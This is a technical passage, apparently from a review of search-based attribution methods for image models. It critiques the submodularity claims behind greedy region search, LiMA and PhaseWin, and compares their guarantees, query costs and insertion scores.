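The 2024 search raised average highest confidence from HSIC's 0.2493 to 0.4513, a gain of 81 per cent. The gain over HSIC varied by network, from 23 per cent on EfficientNetV2-M to 84 per cent on MobileNetV2. The gain over RISE, a stronger baseline, was 19 per cent. RISE had the better insertion score, and the two methods were almost equal when prefixes could reveal only a quarter of the image.

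Consistency matters most for these photographs. Without it, the average highest confidence fell from 0.4513 to 0.2600, whereas without collaboration it fell only to 0.4220. The reason may be the two-sided formula. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.05, removing regions can lower that probability by at most 0.05, so the removal part can reward a good choice only slightly. It can still penalise a bad choice heavily, because removing a harmful region may raise the probability a great deal.

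Suppose that a different photograph shows a bird, a boat and some sky, and that the classifier wrongly predicts "boat":

| Regions shown | "bird" | "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| Bird and boat, with or without sky | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Bird, with or without sky | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Boat, with or without sky | 0 | 0.90 |
| Sky only | 0 | 0 |

With "bird" as the target, F is 1.00 for the bird, 0 for the sky and 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 for the boat. The search orders the regions as bird, sky, boat, with successive responses of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.20, and the bird alone restores the true class.

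### Does a region that restores the true class explain the error?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues said that the highlighted region causes the correct prediction and that the darkened remainder causes the mistake. In the example, the remainder contains the boat and the sky, but the sky has no effect on either class. The restored prediction shows only that something in the remainder, or some combination of its parts, lowered the probability of "bird" when it was added. If the restoring prefix covers a quarter of the photograph, the cause could be anywhere in the other three quarters.

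The full curve narrows this down, because the response falls when the boat appears. A more direct check is to hide only one suspected region of the original photograph. Hiding the boat raises the response for "bird" to 0.80, while hiding the sky changes nothing. Each check takes one query, but it can miss a mistake that occurs only when two regions are present together.

Restoring the true class is also a fairly easy test to pass. A search tries many altered images and keeps the most favourable one, so some success is likely even if the chosen region had little to do with the mistake. In Visual Precision Search, Chen and colleagues report how often a limited region corrected the detector's mistake. On misclassified COCO objects, their search succeeded in 69.7 per cent of cases, D-RISE in 50.3 per cent and Grad-CAM in 38.4 per cent. Grad-CAM's insertion score was only 0.1091, about a third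 of the search's 0.3357, so an ordering can correct many mistakes without being very faithful. A stricter control would run the same search for a class that is neither the true label nor the prediction. If that class rises just as high, restoring the true class is weak evidence about the original error.

The true label can be wrong. If someone labelled a photograph of a boat as "bird", a search using that label would still look for regions that raise the "bird" score, and would identify the boat as the cause of an error even though the model's prediction was correct.

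Explaining the predicted class as well helps to separate these cases. Gu and colleagues test misclassified images with both targets. In the example, F for "boat" is 0.90 + 0.70 − 0.05 = 1.55 for the boat region, compared with 0 for the sky and −0.15 for the bird. The same region prevents the correct answer and supports the wrong one, which is better evidence about the mistake than either result alone. The two searches sometimes select different regions, for instance when a shadow across the bird hides its markings and lowers the "bird" score without looking like a boat.

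By 2025, Chen and colleagues had adopted a more cautious interpretation. They look for when the true class first scores higher than the wrong one as regions are revealed, and call the revealed part "model-level counterfactual evidence" instead of a formally identified cause. This wording fits the experiment better, because the search shows that the classifier would have predicted a different class if a particular part of the photograph had been replaced by black fill, but not why it learned to respond to that part.

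## Greedy search and whether its guarantee applies

The searches in the toy examples all added one region at a time and never took one back. This is greedy search:

1. Start with no regions.
2. For every remaining region, compute the objective with that region added.
3. Add the region that gives the highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has k regions, or all n for a complete ordering.

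Greedy search tests kn − k(k − 1)/2 candidates to select k of n regions, as Chen and colleagues calculated in 2025. For ten regions out of fifty, that is 455 candidates, compared with about 10 billion subsets of that size. Greedy search leaves nearly all of these subsets untested, so it can miss the best one. In 2024, Chen and colleagues justified using it with a 1978 theorem, which guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible value. The guarantee holds only if the objective meets two conditions, and the objectives used for images generally do not.

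### The theorem and its proof

Write gain(i | S) for the marginal gain of region i, the change in F when i joins the subset S. The two conditions are:

- F is monotone if gain(i | S) is never negative.
- F is submodular if gain(i | S) ≥ gain(i | T) whenever T contains all of S and i is not in T. A region never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one inside it.

Submodularity can also be stated in terms of pairs of regions. The interaction of i and j in the context S is the amount by which the presence of j changes the gain of i:

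interaction(i, j | S) = gain(i | S with j) − gain(i | S)

A function is submodular if no interaction is positive in any context. It is supermodular if no interaction is negative, so gains never shrink. If every interaction is zero, the function is additive, and the value of a subset is a constant plus the fixed weights of its regions.

The response in the earlier photograph of two birds and a nest is monotone and submodular. The first bird revealed adds 0.60, the second adds nothing, and the nest always adds 0.25. The response in the photograph of one bird on a lake is monotone but not submodular, because B, one half of the bird, adds 0.10 to an empty picture but 0.70 once A is visible.

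Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved that if F is monotone and submodular and F(∅) = 0, the k regions chosen by greedy search have a value of at least

(1 − 1/e) · F(O), or about 0.632 · F(O)

where O is the best subset of k regions. The proof is short. Let S be the set that greedy search has built so far, and let d be the gain of the next region it adds.

1. Adding all of O to S gives a value of at least F(O), because F is monotone.
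2. Suppose the regions of O join S one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would add to S alone, and that is at most d, because greedy search picks the largest gain. There are at most k of them, so F(O) ≤ F(S) + k · d.
3. Rearranging gives d ≥ [F(O) − F(S)]/k. Each greedy step therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to F(O).
4. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k · F(O), which is never more than F(O)/e.

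The guarantee is stronger for small sets, at 100 per cent for one region, 75 per cent for two and about 65 per cent for ten. It also holds for every prefix of a greedy ordering, because the first t steps are the same whatever the final size. For example, the first five regions achieve at least 63 per cent of the response of the best five. If the response G met both conditions, a greedy search on G would therefore achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible insertion score.

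Even if the theorem's conditions held, its guarantee would be weak. An insertion score cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.632 is enough to satisfy the guarantee. In Gu and colleagues' comparison on CLIP, both RISE and HSIC averaged more than that without any search, so the theorem could not explain why greedy search scored higher than they did.

The bird on the lake shows what can happen when the theorem's conditions do not hold. The greedy search on G that starts with the water reaches only 0.40 with two regions, which is 50 per cent of the 0.80 from the two halves of the bird. Under those conditions, the theorem would guarantee at least 75 per cent. The result can be much worse. If each half of the bird gave nothing alone, the two together gave 0.90, and the water always added 0.01, greedy search would start with the water and reach only 0.01 after two steps, about 1 per cent of the best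 pair's response.

### The 2024 proof of submodularity

Chen and colleagues (2024) claim that their four-part objective is monotone and submodular, provided the added region "is contributing to model interpretation". For each term, they compare the gain from adding a region to a small set with the gain from adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

The submodularity proof uses a first-order Taylor approximation for the confidence, consistency and collaboration terms. If a region is small, the gain from adding it is roughly the slope of the function at the current image multiplied by the change in the image. The argument is that this product is small for both the smaller and the larger set of regions, so the difference between the two gains is approximately zero. For the effectiveness term, the argument is that adding a region to the larger set gains no more than adding it to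 the smaller one. The conclusion that the whole objective is submodular comes from adding three differences of about zero to one with the right sign.

But submodularity depends on the sign of the difference between the gains, and "approximately zero" doesn't determine that sign. In the toy photograph, the gains of B are 0.10 and 0.70. Calling both gains small makes their difference of 0.60 look small too.

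Dividing the image more finely doesn't repair the argument. Shrinking a region reduces its gain and the difference between its gains on two sets in the same proportion. However small the region is, its gain relative to its size can be very different in a nearly empty picture and a nearly complete one. The regions in the bird experiments were also not especially small, with 25 per image, each covering 4 per cent of the picture.

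The monotonicity proof also conflicts with the submodularity proof. Chen and colleagues set the product of slope and change to zero to show that the confidence term is submodular, but they take the same product to be positive to show that the term is monotone. The product can be small and positive, but whether gains diminish then depends on its exact size on each set, which the submodularity proof leaves out.

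The argument for effectiveness also fails, although it needs no Taylor approximation. A new region contributes the distance from its feature vector to its nearest neighbour, but it may also become the nearest neighbour of regions already in the set, which lowers their contributions. Chen and colleagues assert that this loss is at least as large in the larger set, because more regions could be affected. As a counterexample, suppose two regions have perpendicular feature vectors, at distance 1 from each other, and a new region's vector lies halfway between them, at distance 0.293 from both.

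| Regions already selected | Effectiveness before | Effectiveness after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two perpendicular regions | 2.000 | 0.879 | −1.121 |
| The same two and an exact duplicate of each | 0 | 0.293 | +0.293 |

In the larger set, every region already has a duplicate at distance zero, so adding the new one cannot reduce any region's distance to its nearest neighbour. The gain therefore rises as the set grows, which violates submodularity. The negative gain in the first row violates monotonicity.

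The monotonicity condition, that each added region contributes to the objective, can also fail. A complete ordering includes every region, and in a misclassified photograph some regions lower the objective. In the earlier example of a bird that the classifier mistakes for a boat, adding the boat to an empty set lowers the two-sided objective by 0.60. The condition is thus least likely to hold for misclassified images, which the method is partly meant to explain.

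These objections show that the proof is invalid, but the four-part sum could still be submodular on some images, because negative interactions in one term could outweigh positive ones in another.

### Why the two-sided objective is submodular only if it is additive

For the two-sided objective, F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V without S), there is a definite answer. In an appendix to *PhaseWin*, Gu and colleagues prove that it cannot be submodular unless it is additive. They begin by adding the values of a subset and its complement. The responses to the two parts cancel, which leaves

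F(S) + F(V without S) = 2 · G(V)

for every S. In the toy photograph the sum is always 1.80: the whole bird has 1.40 and the lake 0.40, while half of the bird has 0.60 and the rest of the picture 1.20.

Suppose F is submodular. Equivalently, F(X) + F(Y) ≥ F(X ∪ Y) + F(X ∩ Y) for all subsets X and Y, where X ∪ Y contains the regions in either subset and X ∩ Y those in both. Gu and colleagues apply this inequality to the complements of X and Y, then replace the value of each complement with 2 · G(V) minus the value of the original subset. The minus signs reverse the inequality, so F(X) + F(Y) ≤ F(X ∪ Y) + F(X ∩ Y), which means F is also supermodular. A function that is both submodular and supermodular has no positive or negative interactions, so it is additive.

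The same identity gives a second proof that is easier to picture. It implies that a region adds exactly as much to F when it comes first as when it comes last:

gain(i | ∅) = gain(i | V without i)

Half of the toy bird adds 0.60 whether it is added first or last, and the lake likewise adds 0.40. If gains never grew as the set grew, a region's gain when added to any other set would lie between its first and last gains. For both regions those two gains are equal, so each region would add the same amount to any set.

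The toy objective is not additive. Without the lake, the interaction of A and B is

1.40 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0 = +0.20

and with the lake it is

1.80 − 1.20 − 1.20 + 0.40 = −0.20

This reversal is general. The interaction of two regions in a context S is equal in size and opposite in sign to their interaction when the context is all regions outside S except the pair. Any redundancy in F is therefore matched by an equal amount of synergy in that other context.

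The theorem applies to the sum of the consistency and collaboration terms in the 2024 objective. These terms have equal weights and the two-sided form, with cosine similarity in place of probability, so their sum is either additive or not submodular. The theorem does not apply to the confidence and effectiveness terms, which have no matching terms for the complement. In principle, these could add enough diminishing returns to make the whole objective submodular.

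The theorem also doesn't apply to the 2025 weights, 20 for consistency and 5 for collaboration, because unequal weights break the identity. The weighted pair is still submodular only under strict conditions: no two regions may have a positive interaction in the similarity score in any context, and the interactions in opposite contexts must be within a factor of four of each other. A bird whose halves are recognisable only together would violate the first condition.

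### When the guarantee holds but doesn't help

If F is additive, greedy search sorts the regions by weight and finds the subset of each size that maximizes F. The theorem doesn't guarantee that these subsets do well on any other function, including the response.

The photograph of two birds and a nest is such a case, with F additive and weights of 0.60 for each bird and 0.50 for the nest. Greedy search selects the two birds, which are the best pair by F, although one bird and the nest give a higher response. The response G is submodular in this photograph, so the guarantee would apply to a greedy search on G.

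Gu and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the regions form a row and the response G counts the borders between visible and hidden neighbours. This G is submodular but not monotone. Showing a set of regions or its complement leaves the same borders, so the two responses cancel and F is zero for every subset. F therefore gives a search no basis for choosing between regions, and the search may return them from left to right. With fifty regions, that ordering never produces more than one border, whereas showing every other region produces 49. If G is divided by 49 to scale it from 0 to 1, the left-to-right ordering has an insertion score of 0.02, and one that shows every other region first has 0.49. No real classifier behaves like this, but the example proves that a guarantee for F implies nothing about the response without a further assumption linking F to G.

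Gu and colleagues make such an assumption in a replacement guarantee for their own search, which approximates greedy search with fewer queries. They also assume that the regions fall into groups. The first region from a group adds a substantial amount to F, though this amount shrinks as more groups are represented. Any further region from the same group adds less than the smallest amount a new group could add.

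This assumption conflicts with the identity in the paper's appendix. In a group of two regions, the assumption requires each region to add a substantial amount when it comes first and only a small amount when it comes last, but the identity makes these two gains equal for the two-sided objective. The two birds look like a natural group, yet the second adds 0.60 to F, the same as the first. The assumption can hold only if every group has a single region. The bound on the number of evaluations grows with the number of groups times the number of regions, so it is then quadratic in the number of regions again. The search may still work well in experiments, but this theory does not explain why.

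### How the claim changed

In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues still state that the objective is monotone and submodular, but they change part of the proof. For consistency and collaboration, they now argue that once a set contains enough supporting regions, the slope shrinks or vanishes, so later regions add less. This does happen when a classifier is already confident. But the general claim assumes diminishing returns, which the proof was supposed to establish, and it is wrong for the toy bird, where A makes B more valuable. They also say the method has the greatest advantage when interactions are complex.

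Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a weaker claim in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, which uses greedy orderings to train classifiers to rely on the same parts of an image after it is flipped or rotated. Ruoyu Chen, the first author of both *Less is More* papers, is a joint first author of this one. The objective keeps consistency, confidence and collaboration but drops effectiveness. Jiao and colleagues write that they do not assume strict submodularity for every model and input, because the objective depends on a network's non-linear responses. They call the method "submodular-optimization-inspired" and do not rely on a formal guarantee, although they still refer to the objective as a submodular function.

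*PhaseWin* went through a similar change. Gu and colleagues write that it replaces the submodular account in their earlier conference paper.

### Testing an objective with its greedy curve

The gains recorded during a greedy search provide a simple test for submodularity. If the objective is submodular, the gains never increase from one step to the next. The region added at step t + 1 was already available at step t, where its gain was no larger than that of the region chosen, and submodularity means its gain cannot have increased since. The objective plotted against the number of regions must therefore form a concave curve.

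Both toy searches fail the test because their gains rise at one step. The gains are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.50 when the search uses G, and 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40 when it uses F. A single rise rules out submodularity for that image, but the lack of one doesn't establish it, because the search visits only a few of the possible contexts.

The two-sided objective allows an even earlier check. If F were submodular, it would also have to be additive, so the gains from adding each region alone would sum to F(V) − F(∅). Greedy search computes all of these gains in its first step. In the toy photograph they sum to 1.60, but F(V) − F(∅) is 1.80, so F is not submodular. As with the curve, a match would not prove that F is submodular.

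Gu and colleagues plot the insertion curves of two object detectors on the same image. Grounding DINO's curve is roughly concave, with some local rises. Florence-2's curve is strongly convex. Its response climbs slowly at first and then faster, which suggests that its regions are informative mainly in combination. They conclude that no single rule of diminishing or increasing returns describes both models.

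The plots illustrate this difference well, but they are a strict test only if the search maximised the quantity they show. Elsewhere in the paper, the search maximises F. Such a search may not pick the largest gain in G at each step, so the gains in G can rise even if G is submodular. One image per model also can't show how common either shape is. The algebra is a stronger argument than the plots that F is not submodular.

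### A weaker guarantee

Greedy search can still have a guarantee when gains sometimes grow, as long as they don't grow too much. Das and Kempe (2011) measure this with the submodularity ratio γ, the largest number for which

sum of gain(i | L) over the regions i in S ≥ γ · [F(L ∪ S) − F(L)]

holds for every set L and every set S of at most k further regions. The left side adds up what the regions in S contribute separately, and the right side contains what they contribute together. A monotone submodular function has a ratio of at least 1. A function with a ratio between 0 and 1 is weakly submodular.

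The earlier proof needs only one change. In its second step, the separate gains now account for at least a share γ of the joint gain, so each greedy step closes at least γ/k of the gap instead of 1/k. The guarantee becomes

1 − (1 − γ/k)^k, which is at least 1 − e^(−γ)

For γ = 1 this is the original 63 per cent, for γ = 0.5 it is 39 per cent, and for γ = 0.1 it is less than 10 per cent. Bian and colleagues (2017) improved the bound to (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)), where α, the curvature, is between 0 and 1 and measures how far gains can shrink. If gains hardly shrink, the bound approaches γ.

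The ratio shows how much the removal part of F helps on the toy photograph. For pairs of regions:

| Objective | Least favourable pair | Ratio γ | Guarantee for two regions | Share of the best pair reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | A and B: 0.20 separately, 0.80 together | 0.25 | 23% | 50% |
| F | A and C: 1.00 separately, 1.20 together | 0.83 | 66% | 100% |

F is not submodular, but it is much closer to being submodular than G is, because its interactions are differences between interactions in G. The halves of the bird have an interaction of 0.60 in G without the lake and 0.40 with it. Most of this cancels in F, leaving ±0.20.

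On a real image, computing γ means checking every pair of sets L and S, which is even less feasible than querying every subset. Checking a sample of pairs gives only an upper bound on γ, because an untested pair may have a lower ratio. Gu and colleagues say that their constants depend on γ but give no value for it. If some regions contribute nothing separately but a great deal together, γ is zero and the guarantee disappears. Weak submodularity therefore helps explain when greedy search should work, but it doesn't certify a particular explanation.

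### Why greedy search still scores well

Gu and colleagues attribute the good results of greedy search to how insertion is scored. The insertion score is higher when the response rises early, and greedy search takes the largest available gain at every step. The connection is especially close for the two-sided objective, because its average over the prefixes equals the insertion score minus the deletion score plus a constant.

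The cancellation of interactions is probably another reason. If each pair of regions interacted by a fixed amount, whatever else was visible, all of these interactions would cancel in F, however strong they were. F would then be additive, and greedy search would find its best subset of every size. The weight of each region would be twice its Shapley value, as it is for the two birds and the nest, whose Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.25. Greedy search on F can therefore miss the best subset only where the interaction of two regions depends on what else is visible.

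Greedy search also kept some of its advantage on Florence-2, the detector with the convex curve, where it beat D-RISE on both scores on COCO. Its lead in insertion was much larger on Grounding DINO, where Gu and colleagues report scores of 0.4981 for greedy search and 0.3486 for RISE on RefCOCO, which requires the detector to find an object from a written description. The difference fits the idea that greedy choices are more reliable when early gains are informative, but the two leads are not strictly comparable because the datasets differ and Florence-2's response measures only the overlap between boxes.

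Beating other methods does not show how close greedy search comes to the best possible ordering. One could measure this directly on a coarse division of twelve regions, which has 4,096 subsets, fewer than the 5,000 queries that RISE used in these tests. Once every response is known, one can compute the best insertion score exactly by finding the best way to reach each subset from the subsets with one region fewer. Greedy search might fall further short of the best ordering with fifty regions, where it has more chances to make an early mistake.

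## Reducing the number of queries

A complete greedy ordering of n regions tests n(n + 1)/2 candidates. The two-sided objective needs two queries per candidate, so the ordering takes n(n + 1) queries (2,550 for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100), plus one for G(V).

In the classification tests in *PhaseWin*, greedy search took only about 1,740 queries when 50 regions were requested, probably because SLIC returned only 41 or 42. Two other results support this explanation over the alternative that the search stopped early. On the misclassified photographs, greedy search has exactly the same average for both target classes (1,755.77 queries for CLIP ViT-L/14). This is expected if the count depends only on how the image is divided, whereas a rule that stopped the search early would depend on the model's responses and so on the target class. Gu and colleagues also explained captions for 275 photographs,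 requesting 64 regions each time. Greedy search took about 4,169 queries per photograph with SLICO, close to the 4,160 expected for 64 regions, but only 2,932 in the other run, which corresponds to about 54 regions. They attribute the difference to the segmentation. Query counts from different papers are therefore comparable only if each paper reports the number of regions actually searched.

### General shortcuts

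Lazy evaluation, which Minoux described in 1978, keeps each region's most recent gain in a sorted list. At each step, it first recomputes the gain at the top of the list. If the new value is at least as high as every old value below it, the search accepts that region without testing the rest. For a submodular objective, this reproduces the greedy ordering exactly, because an old gain is never smaller than the current one.

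If the objective is not submodular, a region's old gain can be far below its current gain, so lazy evaluation can miss the best region. Suppose that the response is 0.12 for one half of a bird, 0.11 for the lake and 0.10 for the other half. The search picks the first half and then retests the lake, which raises the response to 0.23, a gain of 0.11. This is more than the second half's old gain of 0.10, so the search adds the lake without retesting the second half. If the two halves together give 0.80, adding the second half would have gained 0.68. The two-sided objective is submodular only if it is additive, so lazy evaluation can make the same mistake with it.

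Another shortcut is to test only a random sample of candidates at each step. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues (2015) showed that for a monotone submodular objective, sampling (n/k) · ln(1/ε) candidates per step is enough to choose k of the n regions with an expected value of at least (1 − 1/e − ε) times the best possible value. For n = 50, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, that means 12 candidates per step and about 120 in all, compared with 455 for full greedy search.

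This result applies to the value of the final ten regions but not to their order. The first sample of 12 has a 24 per cent chance of including the best single region. For a complete ordering, k equals n and the formula gives about three candidates per step, so the chance falls to 6 per cent. Choosing strong regions late lowers the insertion score, which counts every prefix. For this reason, Chen and colleagues reject such methods for attribution, including a variant that splits the candidates into separate pools, searches each pool greedily and merges the results. Splitting the candidates can also put two halves of a bird in different pools, so that neither half looks useful. Choosing ten regions by sampling and then ordering them greedily would partly repair the order, but would require evaluating another 55 candidates.

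Stopping early needs no assumption about the objective, but it saves less than the number of skipped steps suggests, because the first steps test the most candidates. Ordering 10 of 50 regions takes 36 per cent of the candidates of a complete ordering, and ordering 25 takes 75 per cent. The search can rank the remaining regions by their most recent gains without further queries. This is reasonable if the response has levelled off, but riskier for misclassified photographs, where some of the remaining regions may sharply lower the response.

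Coarse-to-fine search first orders large groups of regions, then orders the regions inside each group. With ten groups of five, ordering the groups requires evaluating 55 candidates, and ordering the regions inside them requires 150. The total is 205 candidates, or 410 queries, which is 16 per cent of the queries needed for a full search over all 50 regions. This works if the regions in a group belong together. If one group contains half a bird and some water, the second stage can reorder those regions but cannot place the other half of the bird between them.

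### Filling the ordering from both ends

LiMA, the 2025 method of Chen and colleagues, builds the start and the end of the ordering in the same search:

1. Test the remaining regions by adding each one to the front sequence.
2. Add the region with the highest objective value to the front sequence.
3. Use the regions with low gains in the same scan as candidates for the back sequence.
4. Repeat until no regions remain, then join the front sequence to the reversed back sequence.

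If each round fills one place at each end of the ranking, 50 regions require 650 candidate tests (50 + 48 + 46 and so on) instead of 1,275. Any extra tests to choose among the low-gain regions add to this. Chen and colleagues report that LiMA is 1.6 times faster than plain greedy search. The reduction in tests limits the speedup to about 1.96 times (1,275/650), and the number of tests still grows with the square of the number of regions.

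If a two-sided objective weights its sides equally, there is a good argument for choosing the last region in the first round. Because F(S) + F(V without S) = 2 · G(V), removing the region with the lowest value on its own leaves the remaining regions with the highest possible value, and the first scan has already found that lowest-value region. The argument is weaker after the first round, because the next region for the back should have a low value together with the regions already there, but the scan tests it together with the regions already at the front. The identity also fails for LiMA's own objective, which weights its two sides unequally.

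Placing a region at the end of the order too early in the search can lower the insertion score. In the photograph of two birds and a nest, the response to either bird is 0.60 and the response to the nest is 0.25. A two-ended search on G puts one bird first and the nest last, with the second bird between them. Ordinary greedy search on G would test the nest again after choosing the first bird and put it second, because the second bird adds nothing once the first is included. The two-ended search has an insertion score of 0.683, compared with 0.767 for the greedy search.

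Chen and colleagues report that, across eight models and six datasets, LiMA improved on the strongest earlier methods by an average of 36.3 per cent for insertion and 39.6 per cent for deletion. For misclassified inputs, its average highest confidence was 86.1 per cent higher. These comparisons combine the effects of the division, the objective and the search, so they do not measure how much the two-ended search reduces faithfulness.

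### How PhaseWin reuses a scan

PhaseWin treats old gains as a guide to which regions deserve another test. It works in phases:

1. Compute the gain of every remaining region, and accept the region with the highest gain as the anchor.
2. Set two thresholds at fixed fractions of the anchor's gain. Regions above the upper threshold enter the pool for this phase, those below the lower one are discarded, and those in between wait for the next phase.
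3. Sort the pool by the gains from the scan and put the best regions in a window. The window holds 16 regions for the experiments with 50 or 64 regions, and usually 32 for those with 100.
4. Recompute the gain of one or a few regions in the window, given everything accepted so far. Accept a region or postpone it, then refill the window from the pool.
5. End the phase when a recomputed gain falls too far below the reference gain, which starts as the anchor's and changes as the search accepts regions. Then scan the waiting regions again.

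Suppose the first scan of 50 regions finds an anchor and puts 12 other regions in the pool. If PhaseWin retests each of the 12 once and accepts them all, the phase orders 13 regions with 100 + 24 = 124 queries. Greedy search would need 1,144 queries to order the same 13 regions.

The saving depends on the regions' gains staying in roughly the same order as in the scan while the subset grows. PhaseWin can therefore fail in the same way as lazy evaluation in the example with the two halves of a bird. It may also pass over a region with a low gain in the scan for a whole phase after another region has made it valuable.

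The thresholds cause a separate problem when every remaining region lowers the objective. The anchor's gain is then negative, so the thresholds, which are fractions of that gain, are higher than the gain itself. Every other region therefore falls below both thresholds, and the published pseudocode discards them all at once. A complete ordering needs another rule to place them. Gu and colleagues say that deletion is rare because their lower threshold is so small, but a small threshold does not prevent deletion in this case.

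### What PhaseWin keeps of greedy search's score

On the 5,000 ImageNet photographs that CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, PhaseWin used half as many queries as greedy search. Its insertion score was 97 per cent of greedy search's, and its deletion score was 17 per cent worse.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.6364 | 0.3161 | 5,000 |
| HSIC | 0.6755 | 0.2617 | 1,536 |
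| Greedy search | 0.8239 | 0.1388 | 1,736 |
| PhaseWin | 0.7990 | 0.1625 | 872 |

The number of queries greedy search needs grows quadratically with the number of regions, but at about 41 regions it used only 13 per cent more queries than HSIC and about a third as many as RISE.

PhaseWin lost more on misclassified photographs. The next table averages the results for CLIP ViT-L/14, CLIP RN101 (a convolutional version of CLIP), and ResNet-101.

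| Photographs and target class | Greedy insertion | PhaseWin insertion | Share kept | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | 0.7563 | 0.7214 | 95.4% | 52.3% |
| Misclassified, predicted class | 0.6113 | 0.5665 | 92.7% | 57.8% |
| Misclassified, true class | 0.3977 | 0.3451 | 86.8% | 54.1% |

Over all nine settings, PhaseWin kept 92.5 per cent of greedy search's average insertion score with 55 per cent of the queries. It did worst on CLIP RN101 with the true class as the target, where it kept 80 per cent of the score. On those photographs, the average highest confidence reached with up to half of the image inserted fell from 0.4184 with greedy search to 0.3133 with PhaseWin. PhaseWin therefore loses most when a user wants to find a small part of the image that restores the correct class.

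The gap between PhaseWin and greedy search also varies widely between photographs. In 27,000 comparisons, greedy search scored an average of 4.10 points higher on an insertion scale of 0 to 100. Its lead exceeded 10 points in 13.1 per cent of the comparisons, and these made up 53.7 per cent of its total lead across the comparisons where it was ahead. The lead in this group must therefore average at least about 17 points. Gu and colleagues point out that PhaseWin stays within 2 points of greedy search when these cases are excluded. However, a user with a single photograph cannot tell whether it is one of these cases without also running greedy search.

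They examined the three largest gaps and found that a coarser division closed most or all of each. They conclude that the superpixels had broken up the evidence, which made the gains in a scan unreliable. The diagnosis is useful, but three cases chosen for their large gaps do not show how often a coarser division would help.

The reduction in queries was larger for the object detector Grounding DINO. With 50 regions on COCO, PhaseWin needed 537 queries where greedy search needed 2,549, and the insertion score fell from 0.5195 to 0.4785. With 100 regions, PhaseWin needed 2,853 queries and scored 0.5141. Greedy search over 50 regions therefore used fewer queries than PhaseWin over 100 and had better insertion and deletion scores (deletion was 0.0375 against 0.0410). The same was true for rare object classes in the LVIS dataset. On RefCOCO, PhaseWin with 100 regions had a better insertion score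 but a worse deletion score than greedy search with 50.

On Florence-2, the detector whose response rises slowly and then faster, PhaseWin saved only 8 to 14 per cent of the queries, with almost no change in the insertion score. In a few of the tests on detection errors, PhaseWin did slightly better than greedy search. Gu and colleagues suggest that postponing a region sometimes helps the search avoid a poor early choice.

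### Is PhaseWin linear, and is its guarantee useful?

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that the number of queries PhaseWin needs grows in proportion to the number of regions. With the same window and exit threshold, it took 537, 707 and 1,193 queries for 50, 64 and 100 regions on Grounding DINO. Doubling the regions from 50 to 100 multiplied the queries by 2.2, compared with 4.0 for greedy search. However, Gu and colleagues do not report the insertion score for that 100-region run. Their main results for 100 regions use a larger window and a stricter exit threshold. With those settings, PhaseWin needed 2,853 queries, 5.3 times the 537 it needed for 50 regions.

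The theoretical support is weaker. The proof that the number of queries grows linearly assumes that a region from a new group always adds more to the objective than another region from a group already represented. As the section on greedy search showed, the two-sided objective can satisfy this assumption only if every group has a single region, in which case the bound is quadratic again.

One could drop that assumption and keep only the part of the guarantee that concerns quality. It writes F as the sum of a group term, which depends only on which groups have a region in the subset, and a residual, to which no region ever adds more than ε. The guarantee for the first k regions is

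F(first k regions) ≥ c · [F(best k regions) − k · ε]

where c is at most the usual greedy factor, about 0.65 for ten regions. The bound is useful only if k · ε is small.

Suppose every group contains at least two regions and the response to pure fill is zero. Choose a subset S with one region from each group. The regions outside S also represent every group, so both sets have the full group term, Φ. Their values must add up to F(V), which gives

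2Φ + residual(S) + residual(V without S) = Φ + residual(V)

and therefore

residual(V) = Φ + residual(S) + residual(V without S)

Residuals are never negative, so the total residual is at least as large as the group term. It therefore makes up at least half of F(V), although it was supposed to be a small correction.

The same identity gives a lower limit for ε. When a region is added last, its group is already represented, so its whole gain is residual. That gain equals the gain from adding the region first, which is its value on its own. So ε is at least the highest value of any single region, and the bracket can be positive only if the best k regions together are worth more than k times the best single region.

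For example, in a photograph of only two identical birds, either bird alone gives a response of 0.60 and adding the other doesn't increase it, so F is 0.60 for one bird and 1.20 for both. Since ε is at least 0.60, the guarantee for two regions is no better than c · (1.20 − 1.20) = 0. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PhaseWin would order the regions of this photograph well, although it would.

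Translating the bound from F to the response G weakens it further. The translation uses two straight lines that keep F between a low and a high multiple of G. On the toy photograph with the lake, if both lines pass through zero, F ranges from 1.33 to 6 times G, so the translation multiplies the guarantee by 1.33/6, or 0.22. The case for PhaseWin therefore has to rest on its measured scores.

### Starting the search from a good subset

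In the initialization paper of July 2026, Gu and colleagues address the difficult cases by finding a promising subset before the ordinary search starts. Their two methods for doing this, CoPAIR and TRACE, evaluate subsets by G alone, which takes one query per subset.

CoPAIR groups neighbouring regions and tests pairs of groups. For 64 regions, it forms 16 groups, queries each one alone, keeps the best 14 and then queries all 91 pairs of those. It usually selects the best pair, or the best single group if a second group adds little, and it may add one more group if the response is still very low. Testing pairs lets it directly detect evidence that works only in combination. On the toy photograph, it would find the two halves of the bird together, with a response of 0.80, while a greedy search on G selects the lake first.

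TRACE looks for a subset of a fixed size, usually 8 of 64 regions. There are about 4.4 billion such subsets, and it samples at most 160 of them:

1. Give every region the same score.
2. Draw 32 subsets by adding random noise to the scores and taking the eight highest regions each time.
3. Query each subset and keep the best seven.
4. Raise the scores of regions that appear often in those seven and lower the others.
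5. Repeat for five rounds and return the best subset found.

Both methods then order their subset greedily, keep the shortest prefix that reaches 80 per cent of the subset's response, and release the rest of the subset. Greedy search or PhaseWin orders all regions outside that prefix.

TRACE can sharply reduce a region's sampling weight after a single round. In the first round, a region that has no effect on the ranking still has a 39 per cent chance of being absent from all seven of the best subsets. With the published settings, its weight then falls to about a tenth of that of a region that appeared once. Taking more samples per round makes such chance omissions less likely. On 100 photographs, the insertion score after continuing with greedy search was 0.8408 with 8 samples per round, 0.8718 with 32 and 0.8734 with 64.

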